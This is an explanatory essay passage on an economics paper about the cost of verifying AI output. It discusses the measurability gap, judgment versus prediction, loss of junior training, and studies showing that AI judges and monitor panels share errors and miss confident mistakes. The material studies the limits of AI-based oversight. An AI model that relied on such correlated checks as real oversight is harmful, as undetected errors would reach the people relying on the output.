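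### Measuring the gap

The paper summarises the risk with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that are affordable to check. Suppose an economy has 100 equally important tasks: 40 in the safe zone, 25 in the runaway zone, 20 in the artisan zone and 15 in the tacit zone. Machines can cheaply do the 65 tasks in the safe and runaway zones, and people can afford to check the 60 in the safe and artisan zones. The gap is therefore 5 points, although the 25 tasks in the runaway zone are cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

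If machines then learn to do the 20 artisan tasks, the gap rises to 25 points, but the runaway zone still has 25 tasks. In the model, a wider gap makes AI systems drift further from what people want, so this harmless change would count as dangerous. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge that the real source of risk is the unchecked tasks, and they use the gap as a rough measure of them. The gap is a poor measure when machines take over work that was always easy to check, as they did in the postal service.

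### What follows from the definitions

The paper's conclusion follows partly from how it defines checking. Only checks that can't yet be measured count as human verification. Once a check becomes measurable, as when a program can test whether a piece of code works, it counts as machine work in the model.

In the model, any check that machines learn to do becomes execution and stops counting as verification, so no improvement in automatic checks could refute the claim that people do the verification. Suppose USPS employed people to confirm that each street exists in the ZIP code on the envelope, and then replaced them with a database. The task would become execution in the model, although an observer might conclude that a machine had taken over checking.

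The remaining human checks will limit the economy only if AI output grows faster than people can check the part that is hard to measure, and the definition does not establish that it will. If output grows tenfold and the share needing a person falls from 10% to 1%, the amount of human checking stays the same. If the share falls only to 5%, the amount grows fivefold. The paper does not estimate these rates, so its forecast of a bottleneck is a hypothesis.

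The postal case doesn't settle the question either. Keyers mostly enter addresses that the machine failed to read, so in the model their lost jobs count as execution rather than checking. The case does show that machine output can rise without creating more work for people when feedback is quick.

MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), a press release about the paper, says that biology fixes the time a person needs to check AI's work. The paper's model leaves more room for improvement. Tools that reveal mistakes sooner reduce t, and better training raises S. Making companies pay for the harm they cause raises B by giving them more reason to pay for checks.

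### Does cheaper prediction make judgment more valuable?

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb instead see judgment as what remains scarce. They treat AI mainly as a cheap source of predictions, which people need judgment to use. Judgment includes noticing where an improvement is possible and deciding how good or bad each outcome would be.

Better predictions can make judgment more valuable, as bank lending shows. Suppose the average applicant has a 10% risk of default, and managers think the highest acceptable risk is somewhere between 15% and 25%. If the bank can't tell applicants apart, it lends to all of them, and managers don't need to settle on an exact limit. Once software predicts individual risks ranging from 1% to 40%, the limit determines which applicants between 15% and 25% get loans, so managers have a reason to choose it carefully.

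Catalini and colleagues reply that AI agents will increasingly make such judgments themselves, by simulating the outcome of each choice. They also distinguish recognising good work from having time to check it. A manager who can judge one agent's work may not have time to check the work of a hundred.

The two views partly describe different jobs. Meta's managers use judgment when they decide whether a cruel joke about a politician should stay up, while a bank investigator who looks for the source of a $70,000 deposit is verifying. Judgment can also become more valuable without creating more jobs, because a few managers can set a lending limit for a million applicants, whereas checking each applicant's file takes a large staff.

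### Using a second model as the checker

If human checks are expensive, a company could have one AI model check another. Catalini and colleagues warn that this produces false confidence when the two models make the same mistakes. Their economic model includes a penalty for shared errors, but they don't estimate its size.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models share errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

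A second model can still be useful. Suppose the first model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items, and the second is also wrong on 50 of those. If both give the same wrong answer on 30 of the 50, they disagree on the other 70 errors. If the second model also disagrees with 45 of the first model's correct answers, people have 115 items to review instead of 1,000, and 70 of them contain errors. The remaining 30 errors go unreviewed because both models agree on them.

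Adding more models helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The paper estimates how many independent votes the panel was worth as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18. By majority vote the panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member and about 94% if the models had made independent errors. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items.

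On the same measure, panels of people were worth four to six votes. That comparison favours people because the correct label was the one most of 100 people had chosen. Some of the models' shared errors may have come from reading ambiguous sentences consistently but differently from most people.

More recent models show the same problem. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two inexpensive classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three language models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, at judging whether answers and essays meet written criteria. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

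A language model checking these confident errors would therefore correct at most 4% of Jev's and 13.5% of the Decider's (d in the cost rule). A review queue based on confidence would miss these confident errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch also had the classifiers pass uncertain cases to a language model. This raised accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers. Passing on only the uncertain cases could still save a lot of money, because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the classifiers. As in Kohli's test, some apparent errors may be due to the labels. In one set of essays, nearly half of the averaged human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels and were rounded up.

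Using a model to check an audit sample is also risky. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate less accurate models, because they mark wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same answers. An organisation that audited its software this way could underestimate the error rate.

These experiments show that a second model is a weaker check than its accuracy when measured alone suggests. None of them compared a second model with a human reviewer who had seen the first model's answer, so they don't show that a person would do better. A check that uses different evidence is more promising than another opinion on the same evidence. For example, two models that look at the same smudged envelope may both read "Oak" as "Oat", but a list of the town's streets would reveal the mistake.

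### Where future checkers will learn

Catalini and colleagues also predict a shortage of experienced checkers. Junior employees learn to recognise mistakes partly by doing routine work, so automating that work could leave too few experts later. They call this the "missing junior loop". This is a separate problem from trained experts losing skills they already have.

In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at a level equal to the share of time spent on practice divided by the rate at which experience fades. If people spend half their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience each year, the level is 0.5/0.1, or 5. If automation reduces routine work to 20% of their time, the level falls to 2. The cost to verify is inversely proportional to experience, so checks then cost 2.5 times as much. Spending another 30% of their time on simulated cases would restore the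 original level.

Young people appear to be losing ground in occupations exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of US workers through June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less-exposed occupations. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and they found no widespread job losses across the economy.

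The 19% is a relative difference. If employment of young people in less-exposed occupations had grown from 100 to 110, employment in exposed ones would be about 89.

The study is observational, so AI may not be the whole cause. In an earlier version, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported that the declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it, and that the results held when they left out technology firms. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), they argue that changes in interest rates do not explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring well. These findings make AI a more plausible cause but don't rule out others.

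Catalini and colleagues call the 2025 result direct evidence of the missing junior loop. It supports only the first step of their argument, that there are fewer junior jobs. The payroll data don't measure what young workers learn or how well they will check AI's work 15 years from now. Some jobs exposed to AI may never have trained many checkers, and some young people may gain the same experience in other jobs or start later. A better test would give new staff in heavily automated offices and new staff elsewhere the same planted errors to find, and repeat the comparison as both groups gained experience.

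Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, and AI may make such practice cheaper. A trainee credit officer could review 500 old loans in a few months and learn immediately which borrowers repaid, instead of waiting years for each result. But Catalini and colleagues point out that software could automate any task that people can simulate perfectly. Old loans also can't prepare a trainee for a kind of business that didn't exist when the bank made those loans.

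Postal keyers can read cursive largely because schools taught it, but many US states have left it out of their core standards since 2013. USPS may eventually have to teach new keyers to read it, unless cursive addresses disappear or machines can read them all by then.
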